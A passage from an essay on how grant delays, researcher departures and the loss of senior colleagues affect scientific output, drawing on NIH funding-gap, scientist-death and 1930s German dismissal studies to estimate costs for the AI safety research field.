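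Tham and colleagues included only grants that the NIH eventually renewed, to separate the effect of a delay from the effect of not being renewed. About a fifth of the renewals left a funding gap of more than 30 days, and half of those gaps lasted 88 days or longer. The researchers used university payment records to identify who had worked in each laboratory during the year before the grant expired, and tax and earnings records to find where those people worked for up to five years afterwards.

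The study compared the change in employment in laboratories that had a funding gap with the change in laboratories that didn't. This difference-in-differences method removes any constant difference between the two groups and any trend they share. The shared trend was large. Among people whose funding continued without a break, the share with no US earnings rose from 4.2% in the year before the grant expired to 12.3% five years after it. Anyone who looked only at the interrupted laboratories would have blamed late grants for many departures that would have happened anyway.

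The table shows how much a gap added to the share of people with no US earnings, averaged over the five years after the grant expired. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Group | Added by a gap (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in laboratories with one R01 | 3.0 | 0.7 to 5.3 |
| Postdocs and graduate students | 6.1 | 1.5 to 10.7 |
| Technicians and other staff | 2.6 | −0.2 to 5.5 |
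| Faculty | 0.3 | −2.7 to 3.3 |
| Everyone in laboratories with several R01s | −0.9 | −2.6 to 0.8 |

The first four rows cover about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories, and the last covers 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories. Laboratories with another R01 could use it to pay salaries until the delayed funding arrived, and their staff were no more likely to leave. In laboratories with only one R01, the lead scientist usually had a permanent university post, so trainees were affected most.

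Someone with no US earnings may have stopped working or moved abroad. About half of the extra people with no earnings were missing from the 2020 census, which suggests they had left the country. They could still have been doing research elsewhere, so Tham and colleagues also checked a worldwide database of biomedical publications. Of the extra people with no US earnings, 87% were not publishing, and among trainees the figure was about 96%. Publications miss some kinds of scientific work, but most of these trainees had probably stopped doing research.

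Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. Uncertainty may explain this, because people have to decide whether to look for another job before they know how long the gap will last. One lead scientist said a technician had already started a new job by the time the laboratory's grant arrived. People who kept working in the United States after a gap earned about 20% less than peers whose funding was not interrupted. They were more likely to move to another university but no more likely to take a new job in industry.

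An R01 comes up for renewal every four or five years. One in five renewals is late, and a late renewal raises trainees' chance of dropping out by six percentage points, so late renewals add about 0.3 points a year to that chance. If grants in AI safety carried the same risks, one-year grants would add 1.2 points a year and six-month grants 2.4. That is about a quarter to a half of the 4.5% attrition rate estimated for the core of effective altruism, although that estimate may already include some people who left because of a funding gap.

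The effect in AI safety could be larger, because every grant in this study was eventually renewed. Only about 20% of R01 renewal applications succeed in a given year, and a researcher whose grant ends for good has more reason to leave than one whose renewal is late. Machine learning researchers can also find well-paid work elsewhere more easily than most biologists. But an independent researcher who needs little more than a computer can work through a two-month gap on savings, while a laboratory postdoc depends on someone else for both her salary and her research costs.

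Deciding sooner is a cheap remedy for a funder that intends to renew a grant anyway, because the funder would pay the same amount a few months earlier and lose only the interest. But the decision has to reach grantees before they start looking for other jobs. Short gaps did as much damage as long ones, so an emergency payment two months after the money runs out may come too late.

### What co-authors lose

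When a researcher leaves, her colleagues may also get less done. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) measured this loss by studying 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. It followed 5,267 of their co-authors on the faculties of US medical schools and matched nearly all of them to scientists at the same career stage, with similar publication records, whose own eminent co-authors were still alive.

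After the death, the co-authors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the matched scientists. This measure gives more weight to papers in frequently cited journals. Some of the fall came from losing papers they would have written with the dead scientist, but their output without those joint papers still fell by 5.3%. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear and showed no sign of recovery.

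Azoulay and colleagues then looked at which co-authors lost most. Those at the same institution as the dead scientist did no worse than those elsewhere, and the dead scientist's connections to NIH grant committees made little difference. But output fell by about 17% among the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the dead scientist's, compared with 6–7% among the rest. The best explanation is that co-authors had lost a source of ideas, many of which nobody had written down. The delay fits this, because co-authors would take a few years to use up the ideas they already had.

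A 5% loss per colleague can add up. The average scientist in the study had 47 co-authors on medical faculties, and if each produced 5.3% less, the total loss would equal the yearly output of about two and a half of them. Few people in AI safety have that many collaborators. The loss also depended on how eminent the scientist was. Co-authors of the most cited quarter lost about 11% of their output, while for the others the estimated loss was 3% and could have been zero. The departure of an ordinary researcher with five collaborators would probably reduce the field's output by little more than her own work.

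Death is also more final than a change of career. Someone who leaves AI safety for a bank can still answer a former colleague's questions or read a draft, at least for a while. Someone who joins a company that keeps its research secret may be less free to do so.

### Students, departments and the dismissals of 1933

The economist Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger and crueller shock. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed scientists from German universities, most of them because they were Jewish. Times Higher Education reports that about 18% of the country's mathematics professors lost their posts in 1933 and 1934. Some departments lost many people and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to how productive the remaining scientists would later be.

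Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, used records of physicists, chemists and mathematicians from 1925 to 1938 and found no evidence that professors who stayed became less productive when their departmental colleagues were dismissed, even when those colleagues were very distinguished. An earlier version of the paper found that professors depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors. Both results agree with the American evidence, in which working in the same building mattered less than working on the same research problem.

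The departments themselves suffered lasting damage. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output varies), and the reduction persisted. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. If the remaining professors were as productive as before, the lasting loss was presumably because departments failed to hire equally good replacements.

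The loss of colleagues hurt students more than professors. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, found that when the quality of a mathematics faculty was one standard deviation higher, its PhD students were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors. Unlike professors, who have contacts at other universities, new students depend heavily on the people in their department.

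This finding has the most serious implications for AI safety, where a few experienced people supervise many newcomers. Suppose a senior researcher supervises four newcomers a year, and without her each is ten percentage points less likely to become an established researcher. Without her, the field loses an average of 0.4 future researchers a year. Over a ten-year horizon with 10% annual attrition, each would have contributed an average of 6.3 years of work. The field therefore loses about 2.5 person-years of research for every year of lost supervision, in addition to the year of research she would have done herself.

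The ten-point figure comes from German mathematics in the 1930s, and the calculation assumes that nobody else takes on her students. Another mentor often would, but experienced supervisors are already scarce in AI safety, so that mentor may have to turn away other students.

### Newcomers who fill the gap

Measuring only co-authors' losses can overstate the loss to a field, because other people may take over the subject. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay et al., 2019) looked at subfields where 452 eminent scientists had recently been publishing when they died early, and compared them with similar subfields that had lost nobody. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield, and people who had never worked with the scientist published more.

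Outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge a leading scientist who was still alive. Even after the scientist's death, they mostly entered subfields that were less hostile to unfamiliar ideas, and avoided those where the scientist's former allies still had strong control over the subject or its funding.

AI safety is a young field that may be pursuing the wrong problems. If a prominent researcher leaves and her collaborators slow down, the field may lose progress on a promising method, or it may gain from people trying something else. Ord's point about nearsightedness makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. Counting departures or papers can't distinguish the two.

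AI safety's training programmes have plenty of potential newcomers, but most new fellows still need supervision, whereas the outsiders in biomedicine could already run their own research. Academics from mainstream machine learning are more like those outsiders. They could bring new ideas and supervise students immediately if the field's funders were willing to support work that doesn't follow an established safety agenda.

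These losses could be larger in a field as young as AI safety, because the co-authors in the American study had finished their degrees about 24 years earlier on average, and those with less experience suffered larger losses. But the effect took three or four years to appear clearly, so its importance also depends on when the outcome of AI development is settled. If that happens within two years, most of the effect would come too late to matter, whereas a team can lose its staff within months if a grant is late.
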